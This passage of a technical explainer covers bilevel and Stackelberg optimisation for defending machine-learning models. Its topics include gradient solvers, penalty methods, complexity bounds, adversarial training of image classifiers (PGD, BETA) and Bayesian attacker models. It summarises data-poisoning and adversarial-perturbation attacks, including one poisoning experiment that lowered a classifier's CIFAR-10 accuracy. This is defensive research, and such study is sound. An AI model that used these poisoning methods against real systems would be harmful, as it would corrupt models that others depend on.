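The simulated attacker has to move toward the best reply from wherever it is. For every $\epsilon > 0$, the condition is

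$$\sup_{\|b-b^*(a)\|^2>\epsilon}\;\big\langle b-b^*(a),\;\partial_b u_A(a,b)\big\rangle < 0.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and a negative value means that the uphill direction points toward $b^*(a)$. Naveiro and Ríos Insua print this condition with an infimum and the opposite sign, "$>0$". Under that version, an attacker who moves uphill would move away from the best reply. Their example needs the negative sign, because its inner product is $-6(b-a)^2$.

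The step size matters too. With $\eta=0.4$ in the same game, each step multiplies the attacker's signed distance from $a$ by $-1.4$, so the attacker overshoots $a$ by more every time.

Even when the simulation would converge, stopping it early can badly mislead the defender. The table shows which $a$ looks best when the simulated attacker takes only a few steps of size 0.1 from zero.

| Attacker steps | Simulated reply | Defender's choice | Payoff in the simulation | True payoff |
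|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6a$ | −9.72 | 34.03 | −26.47 |
| 2 | $0.84a$ | −4.96 | 17.36 | 10.12 |
| 3 | $0.936a$ | −4.00 | 13.98 | 12.00 |
| 5 | $0.990a$ | −3.57 | 12.50 | 12.24 |
| 10 | $0.9999a$ | −3.50 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

With one step, the simulated attacker covers only 60% of the distance, so the defender underestimates the damage from a very low $a$. The defender expects a payoff of 34, almost three times the best achievable one, but gets −26 against the real attacker. The defender can't detect this mistake from its own calculation, because the gradient is correct for the simulated attacker.

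Naveiro and Ríos Insua used 40 steps, which is more than enough here, but games with flatter payoffs can need far more. If the attacker's payoff were $-0.03(b-a)^2$, a hundred times flatter, then with the same step size each step would cover only 0.6% of the remaining distance. Getting 99.9% of the way would take about 1,150 steps instead of eight. With many features, the attacker's payoff may be steep in some directions and flat in others. The steep directions limit the step size, and the flat ones determine how many steps are needed.

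### Rating wine under attack

Naveiro and Ríos Insua tested the backward method on 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measured properties and a quality score from 0 to 10. In their scenario, a company predicts wine quality with a linear model, and a rival alters the measurements to push every predicted score toward zero. Training on two thirds of the wines gives the game described earlier, with 11 defender dimensions and about 36,000 attacker dimensions.

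The experiment compared the Stackelberg model with ridge regression, which ignores the attack. Both models faced an attacker who saw their weights and altered the remaining third of the wines. A parameter $c$ set how much the attacker valued a lower score relative to the cost of changing the data. When $c$ was near zero, the attacker changed nothing and the two models had the same error. As $c$ rose, ridge regression's error grew, while the Stackelberg model's stayed almost constant. Training took 131.6 seconds on average on a laptop processor, with 100 attacker steps for each update of the weights. In a separate check, all 20 runs from random starting weights converged within 150 updates.

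The paper's reported times are inconsistent. At 2.66 seconds per update, the 350 updates in a run would take about 15 minutes, not the reported 131.6 seconds, though the training time is modest in either case.

The number of attacker dimensions makes the problem look harder than it is, because each wine has its own closed-form reply from the squared-loss game. With a target of zero, the attack changes the predicted score of wine $i$ from $w\cdot x_i$ to

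$$\frac{w\cdot x_i}{1+c\,\|w\|^2}.$$

The defender could substitute this into its own objective and minimise an ordinary function of 11 weights, with no simulated attacker at all. Apart from the ridge penalty on large weights, this is the kind of game that Bishop and colleagues later solved exactly. Even the penalty is a small obstacle. If the defender fixes the length of $w$, the penalty is constant and the remaining problem is least squares on a sphere, which has a guaranteed solution. The defender could solve it for a range of lengths and keep the best result. (This argument and the formula above are not in the paper.)

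The formula also shows that the error curve can't stay flat indefinitely. The company's predictions after the attack can't exceed $\|x_i\|/(2\sqrt c)$ in size, so for a large enough $c$ every model will rate good wines too low.

The experiment therefore shows that the backward method runs at this size and beats a model that ignores the attacker. It is weak evidence about harder games, where no formula gives the attacker's reply and that problem doesn't split into small pieces. The paper also doesn't compare its solution with a global optimum. Naveiro and Ríos Insua write that, to their knowledge, no earlier numerical technique could handle continuous decisions of such high dimension in reasonable time. But Brückner and Scheffer had already worked with emails that had hundreds of thousands of features.

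### Using less memory

Storing 100 attacker positions is easy when each consists of 36,000 numbers. If the follower is a neural network with a billion parameters, storing 1,000 positions takes about four terabytes.

One remedy is to undo the steps on the way back instead of storing them. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) applies this idea to data poisoning. Naveiro and Ríos Insua suggest it as an extension but warn of numerical error. In the small game, each forward step multiplies the attacker's distance from $a$ by 0.4, so undoing a step multiplies any rounding error by 2.5. After 40 reversed steps, an error in the sixteenth digit grows to about the size of the answer.

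*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that recomputes positions from a few stored ones instead of storing them all. REPLAY divides a run of $T$ steps into $k$ segments, stores the start of each, and then divides each segment the same way, beginning with the last. It stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ positions and runs the simulation $1+\log_k T$ times. With $k=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, it stores about 30 positions instead of 1,000 but runs the simulation four times instead of once. The gradient is still exact for the simulated run.

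### Differentiating the optimum itself

A third method doesn't depend on the path the attacker took. At the best reply, the attacker's slope is zero, and it stays zero as $a$ changes and the reply adjusts. Differentiating $\partial_b u_A(a,b^*(a))=0$ with respect to $a$ gives

$$\partial_a\partial_b u_A + \partial_b^2 u_A\,\frac{db^*}{da} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{db^*}{da} = -\big(\partial_b^2 u_A\big)^{-1}\,\partial_a\partial_b u_A.$$

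This is implicit differentiation, which requires the matrix $\partial_b^2 u_A$ to be invertible. That condition fails if the attacker's payoff is flat in some direction. In the small game, the method gives $-(-6)^{-1}\times6=1$, as expected.

Inverting the matrix directly is impractical for large games. In the wine experiment, the matrix would have about 1.3 billion entries, though nearly all would be zero. The defender needs only the vector $v$ that solves the linear system $\partial_b^2 u_A\,v = \partial_b u_D$, and the hypergradient is then $\partial_a u_D - v\cdot\partial_a\partial_b u_A$. An iterative solver can find $v$ from matrix-vector products without storing the matrix.

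The formula is exact only at the attacker's optimum, so stopping early still causes errors, but they can be smaller than those from differentiating the simulation. If the simulated attacker takes one step from zero in the small game, implicit differentiation leads the defender to $a=-5.83$ and a true payoff of 6.8, compared with −26.5 from differentiating the simulation. With three steps, the payoff is 12.19.

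The defender can also start each simulation where the last one ended. *BROS* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes recent methods that update the follower's decision, $v$ and the leader's decision once each, in that order, then repeat. In the small game, with both players' step sizes at 0.1, updating $b$ once before each update of $a$ is enough to reach $a=-3.5$, because the attacker catches up as the defender's changes get smaller.

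For large neural networks, even the matrix-vector products take a lot of memory. Zhang and colleagues reduce this by working in a small random subset of directions at each step and correcting the resulting bias. In tests that included language models with 280 million parameters, their method used up to 44.9% less peak memory than a standard one, with similar results.

### Penalty methods

Second derivatives can be avoided altogether by turning the attacker's optimisation into a penalty. Chen, Ji and Zhang (2025), in *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization*, review this approach. Write $f=-u_D$ and $g=-u_A$ for the two players' costs. The defender solves

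$$\min_{a,b}\; f(a,b) + \lambda\big(g(a,b) - \min_{b'} g(a,b')\big).$$

The bracket measures how far $b$ falls short of a best reply. A large $\lambda$ makes any shortfall expensive, so $b$ stays close to a best reply. To follow the slope of this objective, the defender tracks two simulated attackers. One minimises $g$ alone, and the other minimises $f+\lambda g$. The defender then changes $a$ according to

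$$\partial_a f(a,b) + \lambda\big(\partial_a g(a,b) - \partial_a g(a,b')\big),$$

where $b$ is the second attacker's position and $b'$ the first's. This uses only first derivatives.

In the small game, the solution has $b=-3.5$ and $a=-3.5-7/(6\lambda)$. The penalty lets the attacker deviate slightly in the defender's favour, and the defender relies on this when choosing $a$. With $\lambda=1$, the defender picks $a=-4.67$ and gets 10.89 against a real attacker. With $\lambda=10$, it picks $a=-3.62$ and gets 12.24. The error in $a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this rate more generally for smooth games with a strongly convex follower cost.

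When the defender estimates the gradients from random samples of data, a larger $\lambda$ amplifies the noise, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal gradients and multiplies the difference by $\lambda$. If each gradient has an error of about 0.01 and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the result has an error of more than 10. Chen, Li and Chayti (2025), in *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, point out that this subtraction is a finite difference, the usual way to estimate a derivative from two nearby values. If the problem is smooth enough, more accurate finite-difference formulas allow a smaller $\lambda$ and therefore need fewer samples.

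### A local equilibrium

All these methods stop where the hypergradient is zero or close to it. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, define a type of solution that a gradient method can aim for. A pair of decisions is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- The attacker's slope is zero at $b$, and the attacker's payoff curves downward in every direction there.
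- The hypergradient is zero at $a$, and the defender's payoff, with the attacker's reply adjusting, curves downward in every direction there.

The first condition defines the reply near $a$, and the second ensures that $a$ is a local optimum against that reply. In the small game, the pair $(-3.5,-3.5)$ is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium because the two curvatures are $-6$ and $-2$. This pair is also the global equilibrium, but a differential Stackelberg equilibrium need not be global. For example, the inferior local minimum near 0.55 in the squared-loss game with two customers is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

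The attacker's reply is also only locally best. If the attacker's payoff has a peak near where the simulation starts and a higher one further away, the simulation can settle on the lower peak. The result may meet both conditions even though a real attacker would choose the higher peak and leave the defender much worse off. The true equilibrium can also lie at a point where the attacker's reply jumps, in which case it fails the definition because it has no hypergradient.

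Fiez and colleagues prove that in smooth zero-sum games, every stable resting point of their hypergradient method is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. By contrast, simultaneous gradient steps, where each player treats the other's decision as fixed, can settle at points that are not equilibria of any kind. The results for general-sum games are weaker. The method converges to stable points, and Fiez and colleagues bound the time it takes to get near a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough. The leader must also learn more slowly than the follower, so that the follower stays near its best reply. None of the results compares the equilibrium the method finds with the best one.

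### How much work does it take?

Most of the recent theory measures how much computation is needed to reduce the norm of the hypergradient to some small $\epsilon$. This goal is weaker than finding a local equilibrium, because the hypergradient is also zero at the worst point between two good ones, such as $w=1$ in the game with one customer.

The standard assumptions are that both costs are smooth, the follower's cost is strongly convex, and the follower's decision is unconstrained. The leader's problem need not be convex. The table gives the best known rates, omitting logarithmic factors and constants.

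| Information available | Work to reach $\epsilon$ | Increase when $\epsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |
| Noisy gradients and second-derivative products | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| Noisy gradients, with one extra order of smoothness | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |
| Noisy gradients only | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |

The first method that used only noisy gradients, from 2023, needed $\epsilon^{-7}$. In *The Minimax Cost of Smoothness in Fully First-Order Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that $\epsilon^{-6}$ cannot be improved in general if the method can evaluate each random sample only once. With smoothness of order $p$ in the follower's decision, where $p=1$ is the standard case, the optimal rate is $\epsilon^{-4-2/p}$. An automated research system did nearly all of the work, and the authors don't plan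 to submit it to a journal. However, they cite two concurrent preprints by other researchers, one with the same $\epsilon^{-6}$ limit and one with the same rate for every fixed $p$.

The constants can matter more than the power of $\epsilon$, and they depend on the condition number $\kappa$, roughly the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the follower's cost function. With exact gradients, Chen, Ji and Zhang prove that some general-sum games require work that grows at least as fast as $\kappa^{5/2}\epsilon^{-2}$, whereas $\sqrt\kappa\,\epsilon^{-2}$ is enough for zero-sum games under similar assumptions. These differ by a factor of $\kappa^2$, or 10,000 when $\kappa=100$. Existing methods match the general-sum lower bound when the follower's cost function is quadratic. For other strongly convex cost functions, the best upper bound grows as $\kappa^{7/2}$, and nobody knows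 whether the gap can be closed. Ji (2025), in *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, earlier proved a weaker lower bound of $\kappa^{3/2}\epsilon^{-2}$.

Relaxing the assumptions weakens the guarantee. If the follower has linear constraints, the leader's objective can have kinks, like the insurer's when it rejected low reports. *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* (2025) describes research on this case in which the target is a Goldstein stationary point, where some average of the slopes within a small distance $\delta$ has size at most $\epsilon$. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) drops the assumption of strong convexity. Its method finds a point that approximately satisfies the KKT conditions of a reformulated problem. The work grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$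 with exact gradients and $\epsilon^{-9}$ with noisy ones, so halving $\epsilon$ in the noisy case multiplies the work by 512.

### The largest problems so far

Researchers have applied these methods to problems far larger than the wine game. Pan and colleagues list the largest model in each of ten earlier papers. Five of these models had fewer than a million parameters, and the largest had 1.5 billion. Pan and colleagues used their own penalty method, ScaleBiO, to train a language model with 32 billion parameters on eight H100 processors.

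The leader in that problem chooses only how often to sample from each source of training data, and the follower trains the model. In a small test, one source had 1,000 clean examples and another had 9,000 whose answers had been replaced by a full stop. ScaleBiO gave the corrupted source very little weight. With larger models, it beat other ways of choosing data by 1% to 9% on two sets of maths problems. These experiments show that the method can be useful at this size, but its convergence proof doesn't apply to them, because the proof assumes that the follower's problem is strongly convex and training a language model is not a convex problem.

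*To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) addresses non-convex followers directly. In a similar test with two data sources and a three-billion-parameter model, its PROBE method and two earlier methods all converged, and PROBE took the least time.

Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters, but found that these gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for standard training procedures. A tiny change in the data could alter the final model abruptly. They had to redesign the training procedure so that its result changed more smoothly. They then used the gradients to poison an image classifier's training data, which reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had reduced it only to 91%.

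In the poisoning experiment, the attacker is the leader, whereas in the spam-filter game the defender is. The language-model experiments have no attacker, and the leader runs the follower's training and knows the follower's objective exactly. None of these results shows that a defender can find a good commitment against an attacker of comparable size.

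## Does adversarial training of neural networks solve the same game?

An image classifier can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the goal as the defender's best commitment in the zero-sum game that Vorobeychik describes. The defender first chooses the weights $\theta$. For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker then adds the change $\delta$, within a fixed limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$.

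### The training loop

For each batch of images, the program first plays the attacker. It starts from a random point within the limit around each image and repeats the step

$$x \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\big(x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

This moves every colour value up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss, and $\Pi$ moves any value past the limit back to it. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it increases the loss. The program then takes one ordinary training step on the weights, using the attacked images as the training data, and goes on to the next batch.

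On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, in seven steps of 2. Each step needs a separate gradient computation, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step attack. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after the attack.

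The defender also needs a large enough set of networks to choose from. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label. No attack can change that label, but the network is useless as a classifier.

### Why the program can treat the attack as fixed

The training step omits the part of the hypergradient that comes from the attacker's changing reply. In a zero-sum game, that part vanishes if the attacker is unconstrained, but here the attack is bounded, and the best attack often lies on the boundary. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, covers this case.

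Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one image, and let $\delta^*$ be the best attack on the current weights $\theta_0$. If the defender changes the weights, $\delta^*$ is still available to the attacker, so the worst-case loss is at least the loss under $\delta^*$. The difference

$$\varphi(\theta) - L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

is therefore never negative, and it is zero at $\theta_0$. That makes $\theta_0$ its lowest point. If both functions have a gradient there, the gradients must be equal, so the defender can compute the slope of the worst-case loss while holding the attack fixed.

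The theorem guarantees that $\varphi$ has a gradient if the attacker's set is closed and bounded, the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights, and the best attack is unique. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks violate the smoothness condition, because rectified linear units have kinks, and that PGD finds only approximate best attacks. They expect training to hit a kink too rarely to matter.

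### When attacks tie

An appendix to the 2017 paper claims that the gradient at any best attack, even when there are several, shows the defender how to lower the worst-case loss. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample. Let the loss be $x\delta$, where the defender picks $x$ and the attacker picks $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x=0$, every $\delta$ is equally good for the attacker. If the program picks $\delta=1$, it computes a gradient of 1 and lowers $x$ below 0, which raises the worst-case loss.

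No step could have helped there, since $x=0$ is already the best choice. But ties can also make the program miss a step that would help. (The following example is not from any of these papers.) Suppose two attacks on an image produce the losses

$$1 + 2\theta_1 + \theta_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \theta_1 + \theta_2.$$

At $\theta=(0,0)$ both losses are 1. If the program uses the first attack, the gradient is $(2,1)$, and a step of size 0.1 leads to $(-0.2,-0.1)$. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both to 0.9.

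The appendix correctly shows that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient. Its conclusion that the loss must therefore fall in the opposite direction holds for smooth functions, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as $|x|$ does at zero.

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) propose a correction called Danskin's Descent Direction. It takes several attacks on the same image and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the example, one third of $(2,1)$ plus two thirds of $(-1,1)$ gives $(0,1)$, the direction that lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the correction improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with rectified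 linear units and batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this.

It is unclear how much exact ties matter in practice. Gao and colleagues argue that, under one common loss, the best attack is unique for almost all weights. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points find clearly different attacks with very similar losses. Both can be true, because similar losses need not be equal. But near-ties can cause the same trouble as exact ties. If the second loss in the example started at 0.99 instead of 1, the gradient $(2,1)$ would be exact, but any step size above 0.01 would still raise the worst-case loss.

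### When the attack is not the best one

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply", because PGD does not solve the attacker's problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues argue that if an attack is the best one within some smaller region, it gives the right gradient against an attacker confined to that region. But the real attacker is not confined to that region, which can change from one training step to the next.

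The danger is clearest with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single large step. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against this attack. The network classified 95.1% of images correctly under the same attack, but none under PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.3%, lower than on images altered by the one-step attack. It had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that this attack produces.

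PGD is a much better stand-in for the attacker. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, but acknowledge that a few isolated, much stronger attacks could exist. A longer search did find more errors on their network for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 93.2% under one 40-step run to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

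### Retraining from scratch each round

A defender that retrains fully after each attack, instead of taking one small step, responds to the last attack, whereas a leader has to anticipate the next one. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating best responses may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game with a unique and provably robust equilibrium.

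A rough example, not taken from the cited work, shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature is 0.5 for spam and −0.5 for legitimate mail, and the attacker can change it by up to 1. If the filter gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers it to −0.5 for spam and raises it to 0.5 for legitimate mail. A filter retrained on these emails gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the feature to 1.5 for spam and lowers it to −1.5 for legitimate mail, and the next filter gives it a positive weight again. The filter's best commitment is to give the feature zero weight. With small gradient steps, the weight would still change sign, but it would stay near zero.

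Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2019) found a similar contrast for data that a linear classifier can separate. Adversarial training may need exponentially many rounds to reach a large margin with full retraining, but needs only polynomially many with gradient steps. These results favour the usual training loop, but neither covers deep networks.

### An equilibrium exists

Gao and colleagues prove that there is a best network to commit to, assuming that every weight lies between $-E$ and $E$ for some number $E$, that the loss is continuous, and that the attacker has a fixed limit on the size of each change. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum and its minimum, so each image has a worst attack and some choice of weights has the lowest worst-case loss.

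Without the bound on the weights, the defender might have no best network. If a network classifies every attacked image correctly, doubling all its output scores makes it more confident and lowers cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the defender could repeat this forever.

The proof gives no method for finding or recognising the equilibrium. Even measuring one network's worst-case loss requires exact attacks, which are NP-hard to compute in general. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 and treated the resulting accuracies under attack, 29.0% and 40.1%, as the maximum for those structures, but the experiment does not show that training had found the best weights. They then retrained the second network on clean images, letting its weights change by at most 3%. Its clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, while its accuracy under attack hardly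 changed.

They also compare three orders of play. The table shows the defender's losses in a version of their example, with the numbers shifted to make them positive.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Network 2** | 0 | 1 |

A defender who commits first loses 1 with either network. If both players move at once and may randomise, the defender uses network 1 two thirds of the time and loses 2/3 on average. If the attacker has to commit first, it chooses attack 2 and the defender loses 0.5. Gao and colleagues prove that the first loss is always at least as large as the second, and the second at least as large as the third. Adversarial training is designed to minimise the first loss, which is the right goal when the attacker can study a fixed network before choosing an attack.

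### Losses and errors

Gao and colleagues make a further claim about the margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct one. A positive value means an error. They claim that training with this loss gives the network with the highest accuracy under attack. The proof in their July 2022 version takes for granted that the lowest average loss also means the fewest errors. Suppose one network's worst-case losses on two images are −10 and 1, and another's are −1 and −1. The first has the lower average, −4.5 compared with −1, but it gets one image wrong and the second gets none wrong. (The numbers are not from the paper.)

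*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the gap between losses and errors. Both players care about errors, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so it gives gradient methods no useful gradient. Standard training therefore replaces it with cross-entropy for both players. With logarithms to base 2, cross-entropy is at least 1 whenever the network makes an error. If the defender reduces the average loss under the best attacks to 0.3, the error rate under attack is at most 30%. The attacker has no such guarantee, because a high loss can occur without an error.

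In a variant of Robey and colleagues' example, a network chooses among ten labels and an attacker chooses between two changes to an image. The first change leaves the network with a probability of 0.11 for the correct label, 0.09 for one wrong label and 0.10 for each of the others, so the network is still right, with a cross-entropy loss of 3.18 bits. The second change gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, so the network is wrong, but its loss is only 1.03 bits. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, although only the second causes an error.

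Robey and colleagues do not say explicitly that the problem depends on the number of labels. With two labels, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin loss does, so the same attack maximizes both, and their objection would not apply to a spam filter. With ten labels, the network can be correct only if it gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.1, so any attack that raises the cross-entropy above 3.32 bits must cause an error.

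Robey and colleagues give each player a separate objective. The attacker maximises the margin loss, and the defender minimises cross-entropy $\ell$ on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),\,y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\; \max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j - f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the network's score for label $j$. If some allowed change to the image causes an error, solving the attacker's problem exactly will find one. For each wrong label, the BETA (Best Targeted Attack) algorithm searches for the change that most increases that label's score relative to the correct label's, then keeps the most successful of these changes. The defender takes a training step on the image with that change.

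Here "non-zero-sum" describes the computation, but the players' real interests are still exactly opposed, since one wants errors and the other wants none. Fiez and colleagues had noted that such games are often general-sum for a different reason, which is that developers add penalties and other terms to one player's objective.

The new formulation also has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Danskin's shortcut requires the attacker to maximise the same function that the defender minimises. When the objectives differ, the slope of the defender's objective can include a term for how the attacker's reply changes with the weights, and BETA's training step omits this term. The term is zero if the best attack does not change when the weights change slightly, for example at a corner of the allowed region, but it is not zero in general. BETA's searches are also approximate, so they can miss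 errors just as PGD can.

### Does the change improve accuracy?

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each with five attacks at the usual limit of 8/255. The table shows the lowest of the five accuracies, which is the closest to the true accuracy under the worst possible attack. TRADES and MART are variants of standard training that balance accuracy on clean and attacked images. The best checkpoint is the version that did best on separate validation images during training.

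| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 82.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, standard adversarial training does about as well as BETA. Ten-step BETA is 0.7 points ahead of PGD and 0.5 behind MART. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so sampling alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 0.5 points. BETA also needs more computation. It takes ten steps for each of nine wrong labels, or 90 attack steps per image, compared with ten for PGD. Robey and colleagues describe the results at this checkpoint as comparable, and *Algorithms for Adversarially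 Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which repeats the argument, calls BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 "competitive".

The difference is much clearer at the end of training. PGD shows robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Between the best and last checkpoints, this accuracy fell by about four points with PGD and only 0.2 points with ten-step BETA. Robey and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to their choice of objectives, but the experiment does not isolate that cause, because BETA also trains against a more thorough search. A defender can avoid most of the loss by keeping the best checkpoint.

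BETA is also useful for testing finished networks. On nine models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses more steps and several restarts. But APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets one wrong label at a time, did at least as well as BETA on all nine. So people who evaluate defences already had a practical way around the problem with cross-entropy.

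The best of those nine models, a large 2023 network called WRN-70-16, scored 70.7% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017 with the same limit of 8/255 but a weaker test, so the true improvement was probably somewhat larger than the 25-point difference. Both scores are now historical. They measure how often the attacks failed, not how close the network came to the best possible commitment.

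## What happens when the attacker does not behave as the model assumes?

Every method so far assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants and the cost of each change, that the attacker sees the model before responding, and that the attacker chooses the best change the game allows. A real spammer or fraudster may violate any of these assumptions, and some violations harm the defender much more than others.

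### Unknown costs

The insurance customer from the squared-loss game had a feature value of 1 and a true cost of 0.4, and wanted a quote of 0. Suppose the insurer doesn't know how much the customer cares about the quote. The customer picks the report $\hat x$ that minimises

$$c\,(w\hat x)^2 + (\hat x-1)^2,$$

where $w$ is the insurer's weight and $c$ measures how much a low quote matters. The best report is $1/(1+cw^2)$, so the insurer predicts $w/(1+cw^2)$. Let half the customers be honest, with $c=0$, and half manipulative, with $c=2$. The table shows the squared error for four choices of $w$. (The calculations with this customer, here and below, are not from the cited papers.)

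| How the insurer chooses $w$ | $w$ | Honest customer | Manipulative customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.0047 |
| Minimises the average error | 0.43 | 0.0009 | 0.0074 | 0.0042 |
| Plans for the average customer, $c=1$ | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0044 | 0.0072 |
| Assumes everyone manipulates | 0.707 | 0.0943 | 0.0022 | 0.0482 |

Planning for the average customer is worse here than ignoring manipulation, because no customer has $c=1$. The error can also be much larger, because a weight of 2 works equally well for $c=1$ but has an average error of about 1.3.

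In a Bayesian game, one player has private information and the other knows only how likely each possibility is. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to a learner that predicts numbers and has a probability distribution over the attacker's goals. It gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. According to *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021), those conditions cover only quadratic cost functions, and the 2013 algorithm has no convergence guarantee.

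Guo and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of smooth convex costs. For a finite number of attacker types, their algorithm updates one randomly chosen part of the solution at a time, so the work per step doesn't grow with the number of types. Having several attacker types made the airport games NP-hard, but the players in this game move at the same time, and the proof assumes a strong form of monotonicity, which rules out competing equilibria. Without such assumptions, Bayesian equilibria are also hard to compute in general.

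Guo and colleagues tested their method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained on 500 emails, tested on another 500, and drew the attackers' priorities at random. Their method had the lowest prediction error. Ridge regression and a model that planned for the average attacker did reasonably well when attackers were similar, but poorly when they varied widely. The test attackers came from the same distribution that the learner used in training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that distribution is wrong.

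### A distribution over replies

The usual solution of a Bayesian game also assumes that both players agree on how likely each type is. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that this is unrealistic in security, where opponents hide information from each other. They propose adversarial risk analysis, which advises only the defender and doesn't look for an equilibrium. The defender assigns a probability $p(b\mid a)$ to each attack $b$ that might follow its own decision $a$, then picks the $a$ with the highest expected payoff:

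$$\max_a \int u_D(a,b)\,p(b\mid a)\,db.$$

In the standard Stackelberg game, the attacker plays its best reply with probability 1. To get a more realistic distribution over attacks, the defender samples possible attacker payoffs and beliefs, computes the best attack for each sample, and counts how often each attack comes up.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, use this to build a spam filter. When an email $x'$ arrives, the filter considers every original $x$ that a spammer might have turned into it. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, it blocks the email when

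$$P(\text{spam})\sum_x P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam}) \;>\; P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x'\mid\text{legitimate}).$$

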